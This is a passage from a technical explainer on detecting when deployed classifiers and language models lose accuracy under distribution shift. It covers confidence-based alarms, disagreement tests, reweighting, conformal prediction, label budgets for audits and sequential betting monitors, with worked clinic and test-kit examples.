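3. On new data, take the share of inputs with confidence below t as the estimated error rate.

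The inputs below the threshold don't have to be the ones the model gets wrong, as long as the two shares stay equal.

The graded classifier gets 50 of 1,000 scans wrong at the first clinic. It reports about 59% confidence on the 100 blurry scans and 99% on the others. If its scores for blurry scans vary slightly around 59%, a threshold with 50 scans below it splits the blurry group in half. At the second clinic, half of the 725 blurry scans fall below the threshold, which gives an estimated error rate of 36%, or 64% accuracy. The true accuracy is 70%, which average confidence would have estimated exactly.

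The threshold method is more useful when the classifier's confidence is inflated. If the classifier reported about 90% on blurry scans instead of 59%, average confidence at the second clinic would be 92%. The threshold method would still estimate 64%, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Garg and colleagues compared this method with others on images and text. The table shows each method's average error in estimating accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling on the old data. "Disagreement" estimates the error rate as the share of inputs on which two separately trained networks differ.

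| Change in the data | Average confidence | Disagreement | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, newly collected images | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Animals, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The method was the best of the three throughout, but its errors were large when the new data contained subtypes of a class that were missing from the training data. Garg and colleagues also prove that no accuracy estimate can work for every kind of change.

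The method is circular because it uses the model's confidence to check itself. Suppose the old camera leaves streaks on 200 of the blurry scans, all from healthy patients, and the classifier calls every one of them diseased with 99% confidence. Without the streaks, it would have got 118 of those 200 right, so the true accuracy falls from 70% to 58%. But only 525 blurry scans now have low scores, and half of them fall below the threshold, so the estimated accuracy rises from 64% to 74%.

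Using such an estimate to correct a model's confidence can make the failure worse. Bahi (2026) tested a correction of this kind in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, using networks that classify the points of a graph, such as linked products. The correction makes two estimates of accuracy, one from thresholded confidence and one from disagreement between predictions on slightly altered inputs. It then sets a temperature that makes average confidence match the lower estimate. But on one simulated change, the correction halved the calibration error, from 0.203 to 0.100.

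On each of five real graphs, the correction made the confidence estimates worse. The largest failure was on a graph of Amazon ratings, where the method estimated 81% accuracy when the true figure was 38%. The expected calibration error rose from 0.085 to 0.432, which is about the gap between the estimated and true accuracy. A single temperature fitted with labels would have reduced the error to 0.024, so the correction could have worked if the accuracy estimate had been right.

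A system can avoid this circularity if its input includes something with a known value. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026) studied networks that estimate how a radio channel distorts a signal. Phones transmit pilots, which are symbols the receiver already knows. Their monitor hides some pilots from the network, compares the network's estimates at those points with noisy measurements, and subtracts the noise variance from the average squared difference. The result estimates the network's error without relying on its confidence.

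The alarm adds up how far the error exceeds its normal level over successive periods. In simulations, it met its false-alarm target in 113 of 135 cases, and in 128 after Darabi and colleagues allowed for more extreme values in the threshold. But a low error on the hidden pilots didn't guarantee good reception. In one test, a system that always used the estimation method with the lower monitored error failed to decode 33–39% of data blocks, compared with 16–17% for a conventional method.

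### Searching for models that disagree

The members of an ordinary ensemble can share a mistake, so the Detectron, an alarm introduced by Ginsberg and colleagues, trains models to disagree with the original model. If a model can match the original on the old data and still give different answers on the new data, the old data don't determine those answers.

The alarm for a batch of N new inputs works as follows:

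1. Train a new classifier g with the same method as the original classifier f. Reward it for being right on the old training data and for disagreeing with f on the new batch.
2. Remove the inputs on which g disagrees, and train another classifier to disagree on the rest. Repeat this for up to five classifiers.
3. Record φ, the share of the batch on which at least one of them disagreed with f.
4. Repeat all of this on 100 random batches of N familiar inputs that were not used for training. The resulting values of φ form the reference distribution.
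5. Raise the alarm if φ for the new batch is above the 95th percentile of the reference distribution.

The training loss in the first step is, up to a constant factor,

Σ_old ℓ(g(x), y) + λ × Σ_new ℓ̃(g(x), f(x)), with λ = 1/(N + 1)

The usual loss ℓ penalizes wrong answers, and ℓ̃ is low when g spreads its probability evenly over the classes that f didn't choose. The small λ gives priority to the old data because, in a simple tally, disagreeing on the whole batch counts for less than getting one more training example right. Training also stops early if accuracy on familiar data drops by more than 5%.

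Familiar batches are needed for comparison because a flexible model can disagree on familiar inputs too. If the new classifiers disagree on at most 6 of 20 inputs in 95 of the 100 familiar rounds, a new batch needs at least 7 disagreements to trigger the alarm. A percentile estimated from only 100 rounds is uncertain, so the true false-alarm rate could easily be 2% or 9% instead of 5%.

This takes a lot of computation and requires the training data to remain available. Nguyen and colleagues developed D3M, short for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring, to avoid both problems. It has three stages:

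1. Train a network whose last layer gives a bell curve for each class score instead of a single number. The base answer for an input is the class with the highest average probability.
2. Take a batch of m familiar inputs without labels. Draw 5,000 sets of scores, convert them to probabilities, and pick a class at random for each input according to those probabilities. Record the highest disagreement rate among the 5,000 draws, and repeat with 1,000 batches to get the reference distribution.
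3. Do the same for a new batch, and raise the alarm if its highest disagreement rate reaches the chosen percentile of the reference distribution.

The number recorded for each batch is

φ = max over draws k of (1/m) × Σ 1[ŷ_i(k) ≠ ȳ_i]

where ȳ_i is the base answer for input i, ŷ_i(k) is the class picked in draw k, and 1[…] is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. The percentile is the 90th for a false-alarm rate of 10%.

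Both papers tested their alarms on three harmful changes. The first was the set of new photographs described earlier. The second was tissue slides from a new hospital, where accuracy fell from 93% to 81%. The third was heart-disease records from other countries, where one model's AUROC for telling ill patients from healthy ones fell from 0.88 to 0.70. The table shows how often each alarm went off with batches of 10 and 50 inputs. The Detectron's entropy version measures how evenly f and the new classifiers together spread their probability over the classes.

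| | Photographs, 10 | Photographs, 50 | Slides, 10 | Slides, 50 | Heart records, 10 | Heart records, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box shift detection | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% | 13% | 46% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% | 15% | 98% |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% | 13% | 64% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% | 24% | 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35% | 92% | 97% | 100% | 45% | 100% |
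| D3M | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% | 38% | 69% |

The Detectron's results on ten tissue slides are particularly strong, since an ordinary ensemble caught the same change only 14% of the time. D3M's figures look competitive, but they were obtained under more favourable conditions. D3M ran at a false-alarm rate of 10%, while the other rows are for 5%. Nguyen and colleagues also chose its settings partly for their detection rate on the harmful changes, which an overseer wouldn't have in advance, and left out runs in which false alarms on familiar data exceeded 10%. Even so, D3M's detection rate for 50 heart records had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs. With batches of 200, it caught each of the three changes at least 99% of the time.

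The hospital test is closer to real use. It used data on more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, from a Canadian collection that Nguyen and colleagues identify on their project page as GEMINI. D3M raised few alarms over the years in which performance held steady. When the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in patients over 85, performance fell and D3M went off more often as the share of older patients grew. The competing alarms also detected this change, so D3M's main advantage was that it rarely went off when the model still worked.

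D3M also depends more on the model's confidence than the word "disagreement" suggests. At a sampling temperature of 1, which the researchers used for everything except the tissue slides, the chance that a sampled class differs from the base answer is exactly one minus the network's confidence. In a batch of 50 inputs, the highest count among 5,000 draws is about 14 disagreements if the network is 90% confident on each input, and about 21 if it is 80% confident. D3M is therefore close to a test for falling confidence and can miss a batch of confident mistakes.

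The Detectron could in principle catch the streaks at the second clinic. No training scan has a streak, so a new classifier could agree with the original on every training scan and still call the streaked ones healthy. But the new classifier would have to be able to tell a streak from disease. Ginsberg and colleagues show that the test can fail if the type of model is too simple for the task. For example, if the true boundary between two classes is curved and the model can only draw straight lines, there may be no other line that fits the old data and disagrees on the new. A very flexible model can disagree too easily, even about inputs that the original classifier gets right.

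Nguyen and colleagues prove a related limit for an idealized version of D3M. If models that fit the old data reasonably well disagree with the base model as much on familiar data as on new data, the detection rate stays close to the false-alarm rate, however large the batch. A more accurate base model makes this less likely because it leaves less room for disagreement on familiar data. Their guarantees also assume that the relation between inputs and answers hasn't changed. D3M doesn't yet work for language models that classify through prompts, because it requires its own special last layer.

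### Reweighting old labels

None of the confidence-based alarms would detect the flat classifier's failure, because it reports 95% confidence on every scan at both clinics. An overseer who knows how the data have changed can detect the failure using labels from the first clinic.

Under covariate shift, each old example gets the weight p_new(x) / p_old(x). Blurry scans rise from 10% to 72.5% of the total, so each old blurry scan counts 7.25 times and each sharp one about 0.31 times. The classifier's 41 errors on blurry scans and 9 on sharp ones then count as 297 and 3. That makes 300 errors per 1,000 scans, which is the true rate at the second clinic and six times the rate implied by the reported confidence. This estimate is correct because blurry scans are equally hard to classify at both clinics. If the new scans also have streaks, reweighting can't correct the estimate, because no old scan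 has them.

Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, developed a similar method for label shift, where the frequencies of the answers change. The weight for answer y is

ω_y = p_new(y) / p_old(y)

The new frequencies are unknown, but we can estimate them from the classifier's outputs. The COVID-19 test in the earlier example gives the right result 80% of the time. If a share π of people are infected, the share who test positive is 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π). When 26% test positive, π must be 10%. The old infection rate was 0.1%, so ω for infected people is 10% / 0.1% = 100.

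For a group of predictions B with similar confidence, the method then estimates how often y is the right answer:

frequency of y in B = ω_y × (share of old data in B with answer y) / (share of new data in B)

In the old data, 0.08% of people were infected and tested positive. The estimated chance that someone who tests positive is infected is therefore 100 × 0.0008 / 0.26, or 31%. This figure is correct for the outbreak and requires no new labels, while the device still reports 0.4%.

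Popordanoska and colleagues tested this on photographs with changed class frequencies, using networks of 20 to 152 layers. The estimates of calibration error were reliable across networks and improved when they supplied the true weights instead of estimated ones. The method requires the new data to contain no new classes and each class to look the same as before.

The method can fail badly when the second condition doesn't hold. Suppose infections have stayed at 0.1%, but a faulty batch of kits gives 26% of healthy people a positive result. About 26% of people again test positive, so the method again estimates a 31% chance of infection after a positive result. The true chance is 0.3%, close to the device's estimate of 0.4%.

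### What must stay fixed

| Alarm | What must stay fixed | Example of a failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | The relation between inputs and answers, and anything harmful that the test doesn't measure | A streak, when the test measures sharpness |
| Out-of-distribution score | The relation between inputs and answers for inputs that look familiar to the network | A dog with the same features as a cat |
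| Density model | The relation between inputs and answers for inputs with ordinary densities | A low-contrast foreign image with a high density |
| Average thresholded confidence | The match between the error rate and the share of inputs below the threshold | Mistakes made with high confidence |
| Detectron | The relation between inputs and answers, which the type of model must be able to express | A curved boundary, when the model can only draw straight lines |
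| D3M | The relation between inputs and answers, and the tendency of confidence to fall when accuracy does | Mistakes made with high confidence |
| Reweighting by input | The relation between inputs and answers, with old examples of every kind of new input | A streak that no old scan has |
| Reweighting by answer | The way each class looks, with no new classes | A faulty batch of test kits |
| Hidden pilots | The link between error on the pilots and errors in the decoded data | More failed blocks despite a lower monitored error |

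## What no unlabelled check can detect, and how many labels an audit needs

Every check that works without access to the correct answers depends on something staying fixed. A better check can't remove this dependence, because two situations can be identical in everything an unlabelled check can measure and differ only in the correct answers.

### Two clinics with identical scans

Suppose a disease classifier is used at clinics A and B, which happen to produce the same 1,000 scans. A pale streak appears on 200 of them, and the classifier calls all of these diseased with 95% confidence. It is also 95% confident about the other 800 and gets 760 of them right. At clinic A, the streak is a real sign of disease, and 190 of the 200 patients have the disease. At clinic B, the streak comes from a dirty lens, and only 10 of the 200 have it.

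| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 95% | 95% |
| Reading on any unlabelled check | Same as B | Same as A |
| Right answers on streaked scans | 190 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 77% |

An unlabelled check can use the scans, the classifier's outputs and inner workings, and any old labelled data. These are all the same at both clinics, so the check gives the same result at both. If the check involves random draws, as D3M does, any given result has the same probability at both clinics. An alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate at clinic A therefore misses the failure at clinic B 95% of the time. Making it sensitive enough to catch the failure 80% of the time would also raise its false-alarm rate at A to 80%. More scans don't help, because they would also be the same at both clinics.

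Garg and colleagues show that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data can be worked out without new labels if and only if the old labelled data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the change allow only one possible relation between inputs and answers. The covariate shift assumption meets this condition if the old data include every kind of input found in the new data. At clinic B, that assumption would be false or untestable.

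An overseer needs only a few labels to distinguish between the two clinics' explanations if those labels are for streaked scans. The diagnosis for one streaked scan favours one clinic's explanation over the other's by 19 to 1. If the overseer picks scans at random, an average of one in five will be streaked.

### Errors that the measurements cannot reach

Gianni studies the same problem in X-ray reconstruction and calls an error blind if it causes a silent failure, meaning that the truth lies outside the interval and no alarm is raised. The laboratory with an unknown shared offset had this problem, because raising the true quantity by 0.3 and lowering the offset by 0.3 leaves every measurement unchanged.

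In a simple Gaussian model, the probability of a blind error has an exact formula. The object is a list of numbers x, such as the densities of an image's pixels. The scanner records y = Ax + ε, where A describes which pixels each ray crosses and ε is noise. The user wants one quantity, q = c·x, such as the average density of a region. The system knows the distributions of x and ε, and reports the posterior mean q̂ plus or minus 1.96 posterior standard deviations s. Now add a defect δ to the object:

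1. Without the defect, the error q − q̂ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation s, whatever the measurements are. The estimate has already used all the information in y, so nothing in y predicts the remaining error.
2. The defect changes the true quantity by c·δ and the measurements by Aδ. The estimate is a constant plus a weighted sum of the measurements, with weights L, so it changes by L·Aδ. The error therefore shifts by e = c·δ − L·Aδ.
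3. The alarm depends only on the measurements, which the defect shifts by a fixed amount. By step 1, whether the alarm goes off is independent of whether the interval misses the truth, so the two probabilities multiply.

P(blind) = P(no alarm) × [Φ(−1.96 − e/s) + Φ(−1.96 + e/s)]

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable is below z.

If no ray crosses the defect, Aδ = 0 and the measurements are the same with or without it. The alarm then goes off only at its false-alarm rate, say 5%, however large the defect is. The interval misses q without an alarm 81% of the time if the defect moves q by 3s, and 95% of the time if it moves q by 5s. The product formula holds only for a correct Gaussian model, averaged over objects from the prior. But the argument about Aδ = 0 holds for any system, because the system's diagnostics and interval come from the same measurements.

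Gianni tested this on real CT images, using simulated measurements that left out every ray through a hidden disc. Two systems reconstructed the images using a neural network trained on similar images. On ordinary images, their raw 95% intervals for the disc's average density contained the true value about 70% of the time, so Gianni widened them by a factor of 2.1 to 2.3. The alarm combined nine diagnostics, and its threshold was set for a 5% false-alarm rate.

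Before running any trials, Gianni fixed a list of 240 errors, such as dense spots, voids and patches from unrelated objects, and computed a blindness score for each by applying the product formula to local approximations of the network. The score's rank correlation with how often each error was blind was 0.79 for one system and 0.84 for the other, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Spots and voids inside the hidden disc never set off either alarm, and the first system missed them confidently in 53% of trials. The brightest spots were blind 87% of the time and the faintest 35%.

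However, the learned score was no better than a simple physics baseline, which had correlations of 0.80 and 0.87. The baseline used how strongly an error would show up in the measurements and how far it would move the answer, but not the shape of the learned prior. Even knowing only whether the error was inside the disc gave correlations of 0.63 and 0.66, enough to pass the study's threshold of 0.5.

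In another set-up, rays crossed the region but were heavily weakened. With the least weakening, prior information improved the ranking for one system, though a plain Gaussian prior helped as much as the neural network. The raw intervals were also much better than when no rays crossed the region, with 92–98% coverage across three levels of weakening.

The study used images from one source and errors that Gianni designed, so it doesn't show how common blind errors are in practice. But it suggests that engineers can identify many of them before deployment by asking which changes in the world would leave the measurements unchanged.

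### Prediction sets and their guarantee

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage without assuming that the model is good. It reports a set of answers instead of one. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, describe the usual recipe, given here for 90% coverage:

1. Take n labelled examples that the model hasn't trained on, and score how badly each correct answer fits the model's output. The score could be one minus the probability that the model gave that answer.
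2. Rank the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
3. For a new input, report every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 examples, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If the new example comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The histogram in simulation-based calibration is flat for the same reason. The examples must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. If they are, a poor model produces larger sets, but coverage doesn't fall.

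The graded classifier from the two-clinic example shows what happens when exchangeability fails. At the first clinic, the correct answer has a score of 0.01 on 891 scans, 0.41 on 59, 0.59 on 41 and 0.99 on 9. The threshold for 90% coverage is 0.41, so every set contains one answer and coverage is 95%. At the second clinic, where most scans are blurry, the same threshold gives 70% coverage.

Weighted conformal prediction weights each old example in proportion to how much more common its type has become. Each old blurry scan counts 7.25 times, which raises the threshold to 0.59. Every blurry scan now gets the set "diseased or healthy", which is always correct but doesn't help with diagnosis, and coverage rises to 99.7%. The method also requires that the weights are known and that p(y | x) hasn't changed. If 200 of the blurry scans come from healthy patients but have streaks that the classifier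 confidently mistakes for disease, the sets for those scans contain only the wrong answer and coverage falls to about 80%.

An adaptive method, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, instead adjusts the permitted miss rate α after each answer:

new α = old α + γ × (0.1 − miss)

Here, miss is 1 if the last set left out the correct answer and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and nine hits reverse this. Over a long enough run, the miss rate approaches 10% no matter how the data change. But the method needs the correct answer after each prediction, and a good long-run average can include long periods with too many misses.

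Zhou and colleagues' audited version uses a small labelled sample from the new conditions. Half trains an audit model to predict whether the old model's answer is right, and the other half sets the threshold. With two classes, if the audit model gives the old model's answer a 60% chance of being right, the method replaces the old probabilities with 60% and 40%. A variant groups inputs by this estimated reliability and guarantees coverage in each group.

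They tested it on tissue slides, 90% from the original hospital and 10% from another, using between 200 and 2,000 labels. All the methods reached 90% coverage overall, but standard conformal prediction fell well short of that on slides where the old model was unreliable, even after temperature scaling. The audited versions covered those slides better, with prediction sets of similar size. Retraining the old model on the new labels produced sets that were too large and didn't separate easy slides from hard ones. Results were similar on a collection of photographs in which a tenth were corrupted.

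Zhou and colleagues identify the quality of the audit model as the main limitation. Under their theorem, if the old model is unreliable on 10% of inputs and the audit model puts 2% of all inputs in the wrong group, the guaranteed coverage for the truly unreliable inputs drops from 90% to 68%.

### Covering every class

High overall coverage can hide a class that the prediction sets usually miss. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) moved an image classifier from clip art to photographs of 65 types of object. A single threshold gave 98.1% coverage overall but 19.2% for the worst class. Separate thresholds for each class, set using the clip-art labels, raised the worst class's coverage to 86.4%. In a move from sketches to photographs with 345 classes, separate thresholds again improved coverage for the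 worst class, but average coverage over the worst tenth of classes fell from 86.9% to 78.0%. The sets also nearly tripled in size.

They prove that without new labels or an assumption about the shift, no method can find the right thresholds in general. The proof uses two worlds with the same old labelled data and the same new inputs. In one, a class also includes a group of inputs for which the classifier gives that class a poor score, so the class needs a higher threshold. A method that doesn't use new labels must produce the same sets in both worlds. If it covers every class in both, its sets are larger than necessary in the world where a lower threshold is enough. Set size matters because a method could cover every class by always listing every answer, which would be useless.

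With labels, finding all K thresholds to within ε takes a total number proportional to

K × log K / ε²

Here each class adds a fixed number of labels to the total. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of labels needed. The factor log K comes from requiring every class to meet the error limit at once.

The minimum number of labels is high even for a loose threshold. With 60 classes, the goal might be 90% coverage for each class and 95% confidence that all the thresholds are high enough. If a class has m labels, the probability that even their highest score is too low a threshold is 0.9^m. Han and colleagues require this probability to be below 0.05 / 120, which takes 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total. If a class has fewer, their procedure has to include it in every prediction set. At 79 labels per class, the sets were still 4.4 times as large as those from an ordinary conformal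 method that used the same labels but lacked the joint guarantee.

These counts hold only if someone can collect labels class by class. If labels come from a random stream, the rarest class determines how many labels the audit needs. In a simulation with 345 classes, some of them ten times as common as others, an average of 91 labels per class left 59% of the classes without a usable threshold.

### A fixed-size audit

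Checking whether overall confidence is right takes far fewer labels. Suppose a system claims 90% accuracy, but the true figure may have fallen to 80%. The overseer wants a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the fall. For a claimed accuracy p₀ and a true accuracy p₁, the standard approximation for the number of labels is

n = [ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

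The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the bell-curve values for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of catching the fall. The result is 68.9, which rounds up to 69 labels. Because errors come in whole numbers, the actual rates differ slightly. Raising the alarm at 12 or more errors in 69 labels gives a false-alarm rate of 4% and catches the fall 75% of the time.

Smaller differences take many more labels to detect. Telling 90% accuracy from 85% takes about 250. The labelled answers must be a random sample of the system's answers. Passing the audit is evidence only that the system's average confidence is accurate.

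### Betting on each new label

Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that rerunning a fixed-size test as labels arrive makes false alarms accumulate. A sequential test avoids this by treating the labels as a series of bets. The overseer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim of 90% accuracy. Each wrong answer doubles the stake, and each right answer multiplies it by 8/9.

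If the claim is true, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality (1939), a player who starts a fair game with 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The overseer can therefore check the balance after every label, for as long as the system runs, and raise the alarm if it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

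If the true accuracy is 80%, the logarithm of the stake grows on average by

0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(8/9) = 0.044 per label

The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so the test needs about 67 labels on average. It takes slightly more in practice because the last bet tends to overshoot 20. The number of labels varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 60. In general, the number needed is roughly log A / kl(r, τ), where A is the alarm threshold, r is the true error rate, τ is the highest acceptable error rate, and kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between r and τ (Cao, 2026, *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*).

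A fair bet doesn't guarantee detection. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) gives the extreme example of a bet that always returns the stake, so it never raises an alarm. The size of the bet also affects how many labels are needed. If accuracy has fallen to 85% instead of 80%, the bet above needs about 780 labels, while one designed for 85% would need about 245. Overseers usually don't know the new error rate, so practical tests split the stake across bets of several sizes.

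The stake also shrinks while the system works well, so a long good period can delay detection of a later failure. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 80% after 1,000 labels from a good period. The overseer can leave the test running, spread the stake over many possible starting times, or restart the test whenever the stake falls below 1.

| Method | Guarantee | Labels needed after the fall |
|---|---|---|
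| One continuous test, threshold 20 | At most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | About 890 |
| Stake spread over starting times | At most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | At most about 380 |
| Restart below 1, threshold 10,000 | At least 10,000 labels on average before a false alarm | At most about 210 |

The second row uses Farran's weights, which give the bet starting at label t a share 1/(t(t + 1)) of the stake. Bets that start later get smaller shares, so they need stronger evidence to raise the alarm.

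### Why rare errors cost more

Most of the evidence in an audit comes from the errors, so auditing a very accurate system takes many more labels. The table assumes that the system's error rate has doubled and uses the same 5% and 80% targets as before.

| Claimed error rate | True error rate | Labels needed | Errors expected among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 69 | 14 |
| 1% | 2% | About 790 | 16 |
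| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 8,000 | 16 |

Even a perfect run is weak evidence when errors are rare. It takes about 3,000 correct answers in a row to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%.

Failures that nobody has thought of are even harder to audit for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses a betting test to decide when a developer can stop looking for new kinds of failure. Its data were about 5,000 records of people working with AI coding agents, in which a language model had identified 538 kinds of failure. The test needed 3,045 labelled sessions on average to establish, with 95% confidence, that the next session had less than a 10% chance of showing a new kind. An ordinary fixed-size test would have needed only 29 sessions if none of them had shown a failure.

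An automated judge can reduce the number of true labels an audit needs. In one version, the judge labelled every session and people checked a random subset to correct for its mistakes. This took only 896 true labels, but the developer had to run 8,943 sessions.

### Late and selected labels

Labels that arrive late don't by themselves break the false-alarm guarantee, but they delay the alarm. If people check 1% of answers, collecting 67 labels takes 6,700 answers. If they check every 100th answer and a failure starts just after a check, the next 99 answers go unchecked. Cao proves that no schedule based only on past labels can avoid a wait of this order in the worst case.

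Unlabelled inputs can shorten the wait by indicating when to collect labels. Cao's monitor starts intensive labelling when the inputs change, but bases its alarms only on the labels, because similar changes in inputs can lower or raise the error rate. For an income-prediction model trained on California data, inputs from Washington, DC and South Dakota differed from California's by a comparable amount, but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. However, a harmless change in inputs can make the monitor request nearly every label. The monitor also needs a regular sampling schedule to catch failures that leave the inputs unchanged, as at clinics A and B.

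Selective labelling is more dangerous than delayed labelling. Suppose a system is 90% accurate, and users report half of its wrong answers but confirm only a tenth of its right ones. Of 1,000 answers, 50 wrong and 90 right ones get labels, so the system appears from the labels to be wrong 36% of the time. The betting test would raise a false alarm after about 17 labels. Delay has the same effect if complaints arrive faster than confirmations.

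Choosing which answers to check can also hide a failure, because an overseer who checks only low-confidence answers never gets a label for a confident mistake. Giving every answer a known chance of being checked, and weighting each label by one over that chance, fixes this. For example, the overseer could check every low-confidence answer and a random 5% of the others, and count each label from that 5% 20 times. Li and colleagues require every true failure to have some minimum chance of a real check, because otherwise the automated judge could keep missing the same kind of failure. The weights give individual labels more influence, so the test has to place smaller bets and needs more labels.

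### Monitors built on these tests

Farran's PITMonitor tracks the probability integral transform (PIT) of each outcome, which is where the outcome falls in the predicted distribution. If calibration is stable, each new PIT value is equally likely to take any rank among the values so far, and the monitor tests for departures from this pattern. It raised a false alarm in 3.8% of 10,000 simulated streams and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 labels for an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for one that began in a small part of the input space and spread.

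An older detector called ADWIN was faster on all three, at 27, 27 and 115, and had fewer false alarms in this test, but it has no guarantee over an unlimited period. Farran's monitor detects changes in calibration, so it does not flag a model that was badly calibrated from the start, and it can raise an alarm when calibration improves.

Other monitors focus on a narrower target or allow for expected changes. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) ignores changes in the overall number of defaults and tests whether a credit model still spreads its risk estimates correctly between safe and risky loans. *WATCH* (2025) weights the data so that it can test assumptions other than exchangeability.

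Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, stretch a small supply of labels with a second model. In its simplest form, their estimate of the error rate is

error rate by the second model's labels + average of (true error − error by the second model's labels)

The first term uses many unlabelled inputs, and the average uses the few with true labels. The average corrects the second model's bias, so a bad second model makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

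In the image test, the error rate crossed the limit at step 600. With one true label and 15 unlabelled images per step, the monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 when it used only the true labels. A monitor with no true labels never raised the alarm in the period tested. For a language model answering questions, adding unlabelled data moved the alarm from step 530 to about step 500, or to about 450 with better second models. These gains are modest, and the tests generally allowed a 25% false-alarm rate. The monitor averages errors since the start, which slows its response to a recent failure.

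Sequential guarantees have assumptions too. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) attached a betting monitor to systems that correct time-series forecasts as new data arrive. The monitor's guarantee requires exchangeable errors. On synthetic errors with this property, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On five real datasets, it raised an alarm in every one of 135 runs, although a valid 5% guarantee would allow alarms in only about 7.

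The real data may contain changes, but the monitor also raised alarms in all 60 runs on synthetic data with no change. Something in the combined system of forecasting, correction and monitoring therefore made the errors non-exchangeable, but the test doesn't show which part. On the real data, the errors were dependent partly because each forecast covered 96 time steps and shared 95 of them with the next.

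The false alarms did damage because each one made the system adapt more aggressively. At one point in the weather data, its error was 12 times that of the same system without the monitor. Delaying the labels by 96 steps prevented the worst failures, but the monitored system still did worse overall. Han and Qu recommend that anyone who claims such a guarantee also report how often the monitor goes off on clean data, and test the complete implementation on data that meet its assumptions.

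## Confidence signals in language models

A language model's answers to open questions are hard to audit because someone has to research each one before labelling it right or wrong. Most users therefore judge an answer by whatever signs of confidence come with it. A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so no single number is equivalent to a classifier's probabilities. Researchers instead use four kinds of signal: the probabilities the model assigns to its words, the confidence it states, the agreement among repeated answers, and the model's internal activations.

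### How to obtain each signal

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, the softmax function gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. The probability of a whole answer to a given question is the product

P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the answer's probability is their product, 0.68. But this is the probability of one exact wording. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 50% and "It's Canberra" 40%. The model is then at least 90% sure of the answer, but neither probability alone shows that. Another common measure is the entropy of the first token, which is low when one token has most of the probability. Developers can adjust token probabilities with temperature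 scaling, but as in other networks, this works less well when conditions change. Companies that sell access to their models often don't reveal these probabilities.

Verbalized confidence is easier to get. The user asks for a number from 0 to 100 along with the answer, which works with any model and takes only one response. But the model generates this number the same way it generates the rest of its text, by writing what training made likely in that position, so the number may not match how often the model is right.

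Repeated sampling makes use of the model's randomness. At a temperature above zero, the model draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Users can treat agreement among these answers as confidence, but they have to ignore differences in wording. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, does this by grouping answers with the same meaning. With five samples, a simple version works as follows:

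1. Ask for the capital of Australia five times. Suppose the answers are "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Canberra, in the ACT" and "Sydney".
2. Group the answers by meaning, usually with a second language model as the judge. This gives one group of four and one group of one.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups' shares:

H = −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) = 0.72 bits

The entropy ranges from zero, when all five answers mean the same thing, to 2.32 bits, when all five differ in meaning. Without the grouping in step 2, the example would also score 2.32 bits, because no two answers are worded identically. Five samples give a coarse measure, since only seven combinations of group sizes are possible.

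People with access to a model's weights can also read its activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process a question. A linear probe combines these numbers into an estimate of how likely the model is to be right:

estimate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

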